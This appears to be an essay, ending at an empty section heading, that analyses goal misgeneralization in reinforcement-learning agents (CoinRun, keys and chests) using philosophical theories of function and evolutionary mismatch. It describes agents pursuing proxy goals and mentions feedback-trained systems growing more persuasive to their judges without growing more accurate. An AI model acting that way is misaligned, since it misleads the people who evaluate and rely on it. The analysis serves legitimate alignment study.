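# Goal misgeneralization as a gap between selected function and current disposition

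## Goal misgeneralization, functions and dispositions

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions in an environment) to play it. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level, but often went straight past the coin.

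One could say that the CoinRun agent is for collecting coins and has stopped doing what it is for. Philosophers of biology have spent decades on what such statements mean when nobody designed the thing in question. A heart is for pumping blood even when it is too diseased to pump. According to etiological theories of function, a thing is for whatever past effect explains why things of its kind still exist. Effects also determine what persists through training, so the idea might carry over. Perhaps training gave the agent a function that its behaviour no longer serves.

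### Training and distribution shift

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to increase it. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level, and 0 for everything else. Its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, was a neural network that took in the pixels on the screen and output a move.

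What a network does with its input depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Before training, these produce more or less aimless play. The training algorithm runs the agent through many levels and records which actions led to more reward than expected. It then calculates, for each parameter, which way a small change would make those actions more probable. Together, these directions make up the gradient. The algorithm moves every parameter slightly along the gradient and repeats the process. The designers write the reward, but no one writes a goal into the agent. Training shapes the network through many small adjustments that make higher-reward actions more probable.

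The training distribution is the range of situations encountered in training and how often each occurs. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the layouts varied widely and the agent could not rely on a memorized sequence of moves. The coin, however, was always at the end of the level. A distribution shift is a change in the situations, or in their frequencies, between training and later use, and "off distribution" means after such a change. Moving the coin is a modest shift, since the controls, hazards and reward stay the same. But it produces distinguishing situations, absent from the training levels, in which heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level require different moves.

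Heading for the end is a proxy goal, meaning an outcome other than the intended one whose pursuit earns nearly the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the general result that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions they consider necessary for misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent will pursue. That depends on what the network and training algorithm learn most easily, and also on the training levels, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure.

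An incompetent agent, such as one that dies on the first obstacle or gets stuck in a corner, also misses the coin, but its path serves no goal. Langosco and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world where a policy has learned to reach a fixed square. A misgeneralizing policy still travels reliably to the old square when the goal is moved, whereas a policy that had only memorized its route wanders at random when the starting point is moved. They consider misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent with intact skills and the wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

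A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the designers reward the wrong outcome and the system scores well by producing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from people's feedback became more persuasive to the people judging them, although their answers were right no more often than before. In CoinRun, the reward was correctly specified. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, and it scored badly by that same reward once the coin had moved. The score therefore distinguishes the two problems fairly well, though they can look alike when designers choose a stand-in reward that works in training and fails afterwards.

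The term has kept its meaning since 2022. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on inputs from outside its training distribution. Bengio and colleagues introduce it by retelling the coin experiment. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize a different reward", and their formal test is whether goal-seeking explains the agent's path better than an unoptimized rule would. But Bengio and colleagues write in their glossary that the system "learns a goal", as if the goal were a lasting part of the agent. So there is agreement about which behaviour to look for, but much less about what it means for such a system to have a goal. Theories of function offer one way to answer that question.

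### Selected functions and causal roles

Every normal heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function explains its presence: X is there because it results in Z. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a noise.

The trouble lies in the word "because". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright refused to read it as "because things like X have done Z in the past", and so left it unexplained how a truth about the present could bring about the presence of anything. Millikan's own definition, from the 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, is openly historical. In rough form, an item has F as its proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

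1. The item is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the properties copied, and it exists because they did F.
2. The item is the product of some device that has F as its own function, and that normally gets F done by producing items of this sort. Its function is then a derived one.

Hearts meet the first condition. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to reproduce and pass on the genes that build hearts. Those hearts also thumped, so pumping and thumping both correlated with survival, but only pumping caused it.

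Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a closely related view, that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Neander presents this as an analysis of the concept of function, whereas Millikan considers it a theoretical definition, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, and thinks people can use the word competently without knowing the definition. Millikan also meant the definition to cover tools, words, customs and learned behaviour, which makes her version easier to apply to a neural network than Neander's.

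Even so, networks in training do not have offspring, so a theory built on copying fits them poorly. *Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a later, less restrictive version, on which a trait's function is an activity that historically caused its differential persistence or its differential reproduction. Persistence is closer to what happens in training, where some features of the network last through the updates and others disappear. The theory also requires the persisting items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances, and it is not obvious what would count as such a population inside a network. If that difficulty can be resolved, a feature's selected function is the effect that explains, through a history of selection or learning, why the feature persisted.

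Robert Cummins rejected this whole approach in *Functional Analysis* (1975), arguing that citing what a heart does cannot explain why it is there. Citing what a sundial's pointer does can explain why it is there, because someone put it there to cast a shadow, but no one put hearts where they are. For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system does what it does. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do a simpler job and the jobs happen in the right order. A station's function is the job that figures in this explanation. More exactly, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, just in case x is capable of φ-ing in s and the analysis correctly accounts for that capacity of s partly by appeal to x's capacity to φ. A function in this sense, called a causal-role function, depends on what a part contributes now and not on the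 part's history.

The heart's noise is a harder case for Cummins than for the historical theories, because the circulatory system does have a capacity to produce a characteristic throbbing sound, and the heart contributes to it. Cummins replies that an analysis is interesting only to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that real organization is needed to get from one to the other. Explaining the system's noise by the heart's noise meets almost none of these conditions. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, so the account draws no firm line between functions and side effects.

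Millikan has a good answer to the charge that functions cannot explain why a trait is present. The later essay *Biofunctions* argues that a trait selected for some effect must have made a difference to whether at least some ancestors survived or reproduced, so it helps explain why their descendants, which have the trait, exist. Millikan does not reject causal roles, which explain how a system works, whereas selected functions explain why its parts are there. If some part of the CoinRun network responds to walls, its causal role is whatever it now contributes to the agent's running and jumping, and one could establish that without knowing anything about the training levels. Its selected function depends on what it did in those levels that made the updates preserve it.

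### Functions that go unperformed

A causal-role function is a kind of disposition. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if it never gets wet. Cummins defines a disposition as a lawlike regularity in what an object would do if certain events occurred, where the regularity is due to special facts about the object's makeup. The disposition of a whole system is then what it would do in each situation it might meet, given how it is now built. Such a description must be limited to certain conditions. Millikan observes that a washing machine's dispositions depend on a level floor, the right voltage and ordinary dirt, and that the machine alone does not determine which of these conditions to include.

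The CoinRun agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin before anyone had misplaced one. The researchers did not retrain the agent between the two sets of levels. They put it in situations it had never met in training, which revealed a different part of its disposition without changing the disposition itself.

Two things can have all the same dispositions even though only one of them has a function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by cosmic accident. The double has all the person's dispositions, but on the historical definition its heart has no function, because it is not a copy of anything. Many readers take this as an objection to the definition. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the usual marks of gold but is a different substance.

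The opposite case, a function without the matching disposition, is far more common. A can opener that cannot open any can is still a can opener, and a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. Millikan regards this as the central fact that a theory of function has to account for, and argues that theories based on present capacities cannot do so. Cummins's theory is a clear example, since it requires that a thing with the function of pumping be able to pump. Historical theories can account for it, because a defect in a heart today does not change what its ancestors did. Sometimes the item has no defect and fails only because conditions that helped its ancestors are missing.

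The comparison with a diseased heart fits CoinRun imperfectly, because the agent can still jump, dodge and cross a level, and it could physically reach most of the coins it passes. Only the target of its behavior is wrong. Any account of goal misgeneralization in terms of function has to distinguish this failure from incompetence.

### The gap account and its rivals

According to the gap account, training gives a system a selected function, which persists after conditions change. Goal misgeneralization is the gap, off distribution, between this function and the system's current disposition, which no longer serves it. In CoinRun, the agent's function is still to get coins, even when it runs past them. The reasoning is the same as for the heart, whose function is to pump blood and not to make the thumping sound that accompanies pumping. Similarly, the coin produced the reward, while the wall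 was merely beside it. Someone could reply that training instead preserved a habit of running right, in which case the agent is fulfilling its function and there is no gap.

One rival account holds that a system's goal is whatever its current behaviour competently pursues, so the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the end of the level all along. Training explains how the agent came to behave this way but does not determine what the agent is for. Anyone can check a claim about the agent's goal by watching it in suitable levels. However, on this account the agent's behaviour is a failure only by comparison with something outside the agent, such as the reward or the researchers' wishes.

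The other rival account takes a system's function to be what people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what training rewarded. This fits everyday talk about technology and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, which defines a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Cummins accepts that people often identify functions in this way but considers the practice unsuited to science, partly because brains and societies have no designers to consult. That reason does not apply to CoinRun agents, which do have designers. The account also overlaps with the gap account, because Millikan's second condition allows an artefact to derive its function from its maker's purposes. The CoinRun designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Intention and training history therefore assign the agent the same function, and the example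 cannot decide between the two accounts.

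## The case that a trained function persists when behaviour stops serving it

To support the gap account, someone has to show that the training history alone would give the CoinRun agent the function of getting coins, and that the function would last once the coin had moved. The argument might run as follows:

1. Training keeps some combinations of weights (the most important of a network's parameters) and changes others, depending on what the resulting behaviour achieved.
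2. When learning keeps a feature of a system because of some effect, the feature's function is to produce that effect.
3. The features of a trained policy therefore have the function of producing whatever effect led training to keep them.
4. Deployment puts the system in new situations but does not alter what happened in training.
5. So the features still have that function in deployment, even in situations where the system's behaviour no longer produces the effect.

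Goal misgeneralization is then the case in which the behaviour stays competent and reliably brings about something else.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no philosopher or AI researcher appears to have published it as an account of goal misgeneralization. Its premises about learning come from the philosophers Nicholas Shea, Justin Garson and Patrick Butlin. Shea and Garson developed their theories for organisms and brains, before the term "goal misgeneralization" existed. Butlin applies similar ideas to machine learning but does not discuss goal misgeneralization.

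### Functions that come from learning

Philosophers who explain mental content in terms of functions usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Training would have to count as a similar process. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that natural selection and learning share five elements:

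- an entity whose features the process preserves or modifies
- an environment
- inputs from the environment to the entity
- outputs from the entity that affect the environment
- feedback from the environment, which determines which features last

In natural selection, the entity is a population and the feedback is numbers of offspring. In CoinRun, the entity is the network, whose features include its weights and the habits of play they produce. The game is the environment, the pixels are the inputs, the moves are the outputs, and the feedback is the next screen and any reward. According to Butlin, when such a process stabilizes a feature because of some effect, the feature's function is to produce that effect. If training preserved a tendency to jump over pits because jumping led to coins, then its function is to lead to coins.

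Butlin takes the idea of stabilization from Shea, who says a system's output has a stabilized function if the system produces it now because of the consequences that outputs of that type had in the past. According to Shea, this can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or contributing to the survival of an individual organism. He groups these three together because in nature they tend to accompany the ability to bring about the same outcome from different starting points and in different conditions. He wants to show why cognitive scientists are entitled to treat brain states as representations. Butlin needs the idea for artificial systems and gives a further reason for extending it to them. Every real learning process is the product of natural selection or design, so it already has a function of its own.

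Garson's generalized selected effects theory is the less restrictive kind of etiological theory, on which a thing can gain a function just by outlasting its rivals. If a synapse survives in a developing brain because of what it does, while others in the same population disappear, then doing that is its function. The theory requires a population, which is hard to identify in a network because it has as many weights at the end of training as at the beginning. Patterns of weights might be said to compete for influence over the output, but it is hard to say where one pattern ends and another begins. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, considers this the hardest part of applying Garson's theory to reinforcement in the brain.

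Roloff defends another route, which needs no population of learned features and relies on Millikan's idea that some functions are relational. Suppose the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On a particular leaf, its function is to produce a particular green, perhaps one no ancestor ever produced. The green pattern inherits the functions the mechanism performs by producing it, such as hiding the chameleon from predators. The pattern needs no selection history of its own, because the mechanism has one. Roloff argues that the same holds for the products of evolved learning mechanisms.

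One could extend this to machine learning, though Roloff does not. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers keep copying PPO because earlier runs of it produced policies that scored well. So PPO plausibly has the relational function of producing policies that score well on whatever reward researchers supply. CoinRun rewards getting coins, so PPO's function there is to produce policies that get coins, and the resulting policy inherits the function of getting them.

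The two routes can lead to different functions. Garson and David Papineau use the example of drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines, which cause the brain to release dopamine whether or not anything biologically rewarding has happened. The dopamine strengthens the neural structures that led to taking the drug. On the generalized theory, these structures acquire the function of making the person seek the drug. Roloff replies that they also have functions derived from the evolved conditioning system, because they formed in a way close enough to the usual one, but does not deny that they might have Garson's kind too. Something similar could happen to a network if a bug in the training code rewarded the wrong thing. Based on its own training history, the network's function would be to produce the mistaken outcome, while a function derived from the purpose of the whole training set-up might still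 be to produce the intended one. In CoinRun the reward was correct, so both routes give the network the function of reaching the coin.

### The leaking gas hose

In 1976, Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's theory of functions with the example of a gas hose whose leak lasts because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so on Wright's formula releasing gas is its function, which hardly anyone would accept. But if a leak can persist because of its effects without having a function, perhaps a set of weights can too.

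Shea responds by giving up the search for one general condition. Only the three processes on his list produce stabilized functions, and the hose is not an example of any of them. This avoids the absurd result, but a list can exclude any counterexample by omitting it, so there should be an independent reason for including learning and excluding the hose.

The best reason to think so is that learning accumulates. Butlin points out that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can build complex adaptations that let a system bring about outcomes robustly. A leak that poisons people, by contrast, never gets better at poisoning them. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million time steps, and each update started from the result of the one before. By the end, the CoinRun agent could cross levels it had never seen.

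Butlin's five elements can also be applied to the hose, though Butlin does not do this. The hose appears to lack inputs, since it emits gas regardless of what happens around it. But we can change the example to a faulty valve that sticks open only when somebody approaches. The valve responds to an input, its output affects the environment, and the environment's feedback is that nobody repairs it. It still seems wrong to say that the valve is for poisoning people, so the five elements are probably not sufficient without the accumulation of many small improvements. Garson's population requirement would also exclude the valve, because it has no rivals to outlast, but applying that requirement to a network brings back the earlier difficulty.

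If accumulation matters, a barely trained network has functions only to a slight degree, which seems acceptable. Butlin holds a similar view about agency, that a reinforcement learning system becomes an agent gradually as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

### Gradient descent as selection

One could object that nothing in training counts as selection. In natural selection, mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, and the environment then favours some of the results. Gradient descent, the training procedure, instead adjusts the model in a direction already calculated to improve it, without producing many random variants and discarding most of them.

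Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, offers a definition of selection that covers this case without requiring either populations or reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. Each state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it, so that improvements can build on one another.

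Arthur illustrates the definition with an example adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens only when they spell a certain phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the lock opens would take about 10²⁵ years on average. Leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes. For a phrase of length L and an alphabet of b letters, the first method takes about b^L tries and the second at most about b × L. The second method uses one lock, with no copies and no competitors. If this counts as selection, the lack of a population inside a neural network is less of a problem.

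Arthur then applies the definition to gradient descent. Let s be the current set of weights, and let the loss L (no longer the length of a phrase) measure how badly the network is doing. Each update replaces s with s − η∇L, where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply and η, the learning rate, is a small number. The algorithm estimates ∇L from a random sample of the training data, so the changes are partly random. Weights that perform well last longer than weights that perform badly because their gradients are shallower, so each update changes them less. A small η, such as the 0.0005 that Langosco and colleagues used, keeps each state similar to the one before.

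Arthur acknowledges that the gradient biases the variation, but replies that this is only a minor problem for the definition. In selective breeding, people control which variations appear in the offspring, yet biologists still regard breeding as selection. The comparison helps, but it is limited because a breeder chooses which cows will have calves and doesn't control which mutations occur. Gradient descent is more like a breeder who can rewrite the genome directly. Arthur includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, so it would be a mistake to rely too much on this example.

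A better reply is available for reinforcement learning, because it does involve trial and error. The agent picks its moves partly at random, and the algorithm isn't given the right moves in advance. Langosco and colleagues included a small bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. The gradient determines how to adjust the weights, but which behaviour it favours depends on the recorded consequences of what the agent tried.

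Etiological theories do not require random variation. Millikan requires instead that a thing exist because of what earlier things of its kind did. Someone could think "selection" is a poor word for gradient descent and still accept that training preserves features because of their effects.

A weight can survive training without having a function. If a weight makes no difference to the output, its gradient is zero, and it can last as long as one that contributes a great deal. Arthur likewise excludes genetic drift, the random spread of traits that make no difference to survival or reproduction, from cumulative selection. The argument for the gap account should therefore apply only to features that affected reward.

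### What deployment changes

If an agent's function comes from its training history, nothing that happens in deployment can change it. Rosa Cao describes a closely related "synchronic" proposal, on which a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, and the present environment determines that pressure. On this view, moving the coin could change the agent's function, and an agent that is no longer being trained might have no function at all. Step 5 of the argument would then fail. A defender of the gap account has to say that a trait can keep its function after the pressure that produced it has gone. This is easy to accept for a deaf ear or a broken can opener, but perhaps less easy for software.

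The researchers froze the CoinRun agent's weights before they moved the coin, so its behaviour stopped serving its function without any change in its disposition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the shift mathematically without reference to the policy. Training draws distinguishing levels with probability α, deployment draws them with a higher probability β, and the worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Suppose a policy always succeeds in ordinary levels and always fails in distinguishing ones. Its success rate is 1 − α in training and 1 − β in deployment. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.9, the rate falls from 99% to 10%, even though the policy would still act the same way in any given level.

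After the shift, the policy's results diverge from its function, but the disposition stays the same. The gap account is therefore best understood as the claim that training left the agent with a disposition that serves its function in some situations but not in others, and that the shift made those other situations common. The function persists because it depends on the agent's training history, which the shift doesn't change. If training continued after the shift, the disposition would change, and the new history might eventually give the agent a different function.

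If only a system that can still learn is an agent, a network with frozen weights has no goals to fail at. Butlin rejects this view, arguing that an agent is something that performs actions, and that an output is an action if the right kind of learning process explains it. Such a process still explains a frozen network's outputs, so the network is still an agent.

### Functions of parts and goals of whole systems

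A heart can succeed or fail at its function, but it is not an agent and has no goals. Butlin attributes functions to the features or parts of a system, and goals only to whole systems with a special kind of history. He explains the difference by comparing two well-known neural networks.

AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, which provides the correct answer after every attempt. Its features have functions because training preserved patterns of weights that led to correct labels. But its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, and the training algorithm would not account for that effect if it existed. DQN learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Its moves affect what it encounters next, and a move that scores no points may be needed to reach a situation where points are available.

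DQN learns this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the estimate in proportion to an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that reduces the value of later rewards. If a jump earns nothing but puts the player in a good position to earn rewards later, R is zero but Q(s′, a′) is high, so the estimate for the jump goes up. Over many games, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that made the reward possible.

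Butlin calls behaviour instrumental if a system produces it because that behaviour contributes to success over a whole episode. On this account, a system has a goal, and is an agent, only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to such contributions. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet does not. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin again concludes that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Butlin does not discuss PPO, but the CoinRun agent, which was trained with it, should qualify too. Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so a coin 200 moves away still counted for about 82% of its value, and training could favour a jump at the start of a level because it helped the agent reach the coin at the end.

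If an agent's goal depends on its learning history, then the CoinRun agent kept the same goal when the coin moved, because its history did not change. Butlin does not draw this conclusion about goal misgeneralization. The agent's goal was always greater reward over the episode, which only the coin supplies, rather than reaching the wall, and it is now failing at that goal. Whether the history really favours the coin over the wall is a separate dispute. On this view, the name "goal misgeneralization" is slightly misleading, because the behaviour has generalized badly while the goal has stayed the same.

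Butlin uses "goal" in a restricted sense, which makes the conclusion less surprising. He says his account does not cover what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. So the agent can be failing at its goal in Butlin's sense while heading for the wall in a competent and organized way.

A perfect imitator is a harder case for the historical view. Someone could record what the CoinRun agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Both networks would run past the same coins. Butlin argues that the imitator is not an agent, because its learning process was not sensitive to what its moves would lead to. It follows that only the original has a goal, which it is failing to achieve, even though no behavioural test could tell the two networks apart. Butlin accepts that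 agency depends on history in this way. Readers who find this incredible will probably prefer an account based on current behaviour.

Defenders of the gap account also have to separate misgeneralization from incompetence, since a CoinRun agent that falls into the first pit also fails at its goal. They can use Roloff's discussion of functions that form a series. A thing often performs one function by first performing another, as a bee's dance brings in nectar by first making other bees fly to the flowers. The CoinRun agent's habits of play had the functions of clearing obstacles, thereby crossing the level, and thereby getting the coin. An incompetent agent fails near the beginning of this series, while a misgeneralizing agent performs the earlier functions well and fails only at the end.

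### Keys and chests

The series is easier to see in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across, and it opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

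Each chest takes one key to open. The training mazes had fewer keys than chests, so each extra key made one more reward possible. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its remaining reward and could not increase the total. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They call key collecting an instrumental goal, and suggest that the agent learned it partly because there are more opportunities to pick up a key than to open a chest.

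The keys-and-chests agent is a better example for the gap account than CoinRun, because collecting keys helped produce the reward, whereas the wall in CoinRun was only next to what produced it. Picking up a key earned nothing at the time. Training could favour it only because credit for an opened chest passed back to the earlier move, which is the kind of sensitivity that Butlin requires for a goal. If keys had opened nothing, training would presumably not have preserved the habit, although Langosco and colleagues did not report a control with useless keys. We therefore can't explain why the agent collects keys without mentioning chests.

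Butlin's distinction describes this failure fairly precisely. The habit of collecting keys is a feature of the agent whose function is to get keys and thereby open chests. In the test mazes, the habit still gets keys, but the surplus keys open no chests, and the agent as a whole does worse at its goal because the habit is so effective at getting keys. This description doesn't require the agent to have come to value keys for their own sake. It also doesn't require a separate key-collecting mechanism in the network, since Butlin counts behavioural dispositions among the features that learning can stabilize.

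Langosco and colleagues compare proxies of this kind with human desires. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they leave. An appetite for rich food helped when food was scarce, much as collecting every key helped when keys were scarce.

Sometimes the agent failed even at getting keys. The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those, leaving chests unopened. The training mazes had so many chests that the agent had probably seldom held several keys at once, so training would have done little to discourage the mistake. In these episodes the habit failed at both parts of its function, getting keys and opening chests.

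## Whether the failure is a malfunction or a mismatch with the environment

If training gave the CoinRun agent the function of getting coins, an agent that runs past a coin is failing to perform its function. The failure could be a malfunction, which comes from a defect in the agent itself, as with a diseased heart, or a mismatch, in which the agent is intact but its environment has changed. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, treat malfunctions as only some of the cases in which a thing fails to perform its function, so missing the coin does not by itself mean the agent is malfunctioning.

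### Normal conditions

To distinguish a malfunction from a mismatch, we need to know which surroundings count as the right ones. Millikan calls these Normal conditions, with a capital N as a reminder that they are not averages. Ryder and colleagues explain that these are, roughly, the conditions that a minimal, general explanation of how a thing did its job in the past has to mention. For example, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers flee. An explanation of how this kept earlier beavers safe has to mention that slaps coincided with danger and that the fleeing beavers had enough oxygen, so both are Normal conditions.

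Millikan uses a mouse called Amos to explain why we can't use average or ideal conditions instead. If someone threw every other mouse into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. Ideal conditions for Amos would include a world without cats and, if he were diabetic, someone to give him insulin. Millikan concludes that we have to look at the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them survive. Such conditions can be rare. For example, sperm tails are for reaching an ovum, even though very few sperm reach one.

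A male hoverfly spends much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. The fly turns to intercept the female rather than heading straight for her. If her image is θ degrees from the centre of his retina and moving across it at ω degrees per second, he turns by θ − ω/10 ± 180 degrees. For an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives a turn of 130 degrees. The rule works because females are all about the same size, so males first notice them from about 0.7 metres away, and because they cruise at about 8 metres per second.

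The fly's ability to make the right turn depends mostly on whether his body is working, but whether the turn brings him to a female also depends on the wind and on her size and speed. He is malfunctioning if he turns the wrong way because of a damaged nerve, but not if he turns correctly and misses because the females have become faster.

In CoinRun, a coin at the right-hand end of the level is a Normal condition for getting coins, because any explanation of how running right led to coins in training has to mention where the coins were. Jumping over pits is more like the hoverfly's turn, since it depends mainly on the agent's internal workings. When the researchers moved the coin, they removed that Normal condition but didn't change the network. Millikan (1993), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, defines a healthy animal as one whose parts can perform their functions adequately in appropriate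 surroundings. The CoinRun agent passes this test, since it would still reach the coin as reliably as before in the original levels. An agent with corrupted weights that fell into pits even in those levels would fail it.

### Four types of mismatch

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch as a change in the environment that prevents a biological trait from producing its selected effects, or makes it worse at producing them. The change need not be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats, and these do nothing where there are no cats, but the mice are better off. Cofnas distinguishes four types:

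1. Underdevelopment. The trait does not develop properly. Thalidomide in the womb can stunt a child's arms and hands so that they cannot grasp.
2. Ineffectiveness. The trait develops properly but no longer has its effect. White peppered moths were hard to see against lichen-covered trees until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark.
3. Misrepresentation. The organism misrepresents its surroundings or fails to represent them. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere is also downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would take them up into it.
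4. Misresponse. The organism represents its surroundings but responds in ways that no longer achieve the biological goal. Cats hunt by stalking, pouncing, killing and eating. In an apartment these steps come apart, and the cat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish.

Ineffectiveness fits the CoinRun agent best, because its habit of running right developed fully but the coin was no longer where the habit led. The failure is harder to describe as the agent misrepresenting the end of the level as the coin's location, because Millikan's theory of representation, which Cofnas uses, requires a representation to vary with what it represents. A beaver's tail slap represents danger and not oxygen, because beavers slap when there is danger, while oxygen is always present. In training, the coin was always to the right, so nothing in the agent needed to vary with the coin's direction.

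Some experimental evidence also counts against misrepresentation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) also trained agents on CoinRun with PPO, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin cannot have caused the agent to start misrepresenting it. However, Langosco and colleagues found that even an agent trained only with coins at the end missed misplaced coins less often than one would expect if it could not see them. Their agents may therefore have kept some sensitivity to coins, so the classification is uncertain.

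Other misgeneralizing agents fit other types. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted lines, this looks like misrepresentation, with a familiar cue attached to the wrong sort of object. The keys-and-chests agent is closer to misresponse, because it treats keys as if they were still scarce. Cofnas describes something similar in cats. Prey often escapes, so cats have a stronger drive to stalk than to kill, and a stronger drive to kill than to eat. If someone keeps supplying mice to a cat in a closed room, where they can't escape, the cat eats several, kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks them. Like the agent, the cat keeps performing the early steps when they no longer lead to the last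 one.

### Intact mechanisms that pursue the wrong thing

A white moth on a dark tree and the CoinRun agent both fail because they are mismatched with their environments, but they fail in different ways. The moth is merely easy to see, whereas the agent competently achieves something other than what it was selected for, getting past every obstacle and arriving at a definite place.

Better examples come from behaviour. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that male jewel beetles prefer certain beer bottles to females because the bottles exaggerate the females' colour, gloss and texture. The beetles find the bottles and try to mate with them. The paper also discusses the human taste for sweet food, which once led people to calorie-rich food such as ripe fruit and now contributes to metabolic and cardiovascular disease. People can use plenty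 of skill to satisfy this preference, such as when they drive to a shop and buy something sweet.

Sugar, however, is more like the surplus keys than the end of a CoinRun level. It contains calories, so the preference still gets people energy, but they already have enough. Sugar-free sweeteners are closer to the CoinRun case because they provide sweetness without calories, just as the end of the level now provides the wall without the coin. Cofnas draws a similar distinction, listing refined sugar as an exaggerated cue and artificial sweetener as a cue attached to the wrong type of object.

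The bacteria in the wrong hemisphere also resemble the agent because they swim steadily in a direction that used to be right and do not detect oxygen, just as the agent may not detect coins. But following a magnetic field takes far less skill than crossing a level full of enemies. People who buy sweeteners have the skill, but they can also read the label and change their minds, which an agent with frozen weights cannot do. So biology has examples of intact mechanisms that reliably lead to the wrong thing, though none of these matches the agent in every respect.

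It is also unclear whether reaching the wall counts as competence. Millikan reserves "competence" for behaviour that fulfils a biological purpose in the way it historically did. Hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds as well as females. By Millikan's standard, a hoverfly chasing a bird is competent at turning in response to a moving image, but it chases the bird only by accident. The CoinRun agent would likewise be competent at jumping and dodging, but would reach the wall by accident. Millikan calls a result accidental if it does not explain why the mechanism exists, even if the result happens every time. Langosco and colleagues use "competently" more loosely, for success at whatever the agent appears to pursue.

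### The case for a defect

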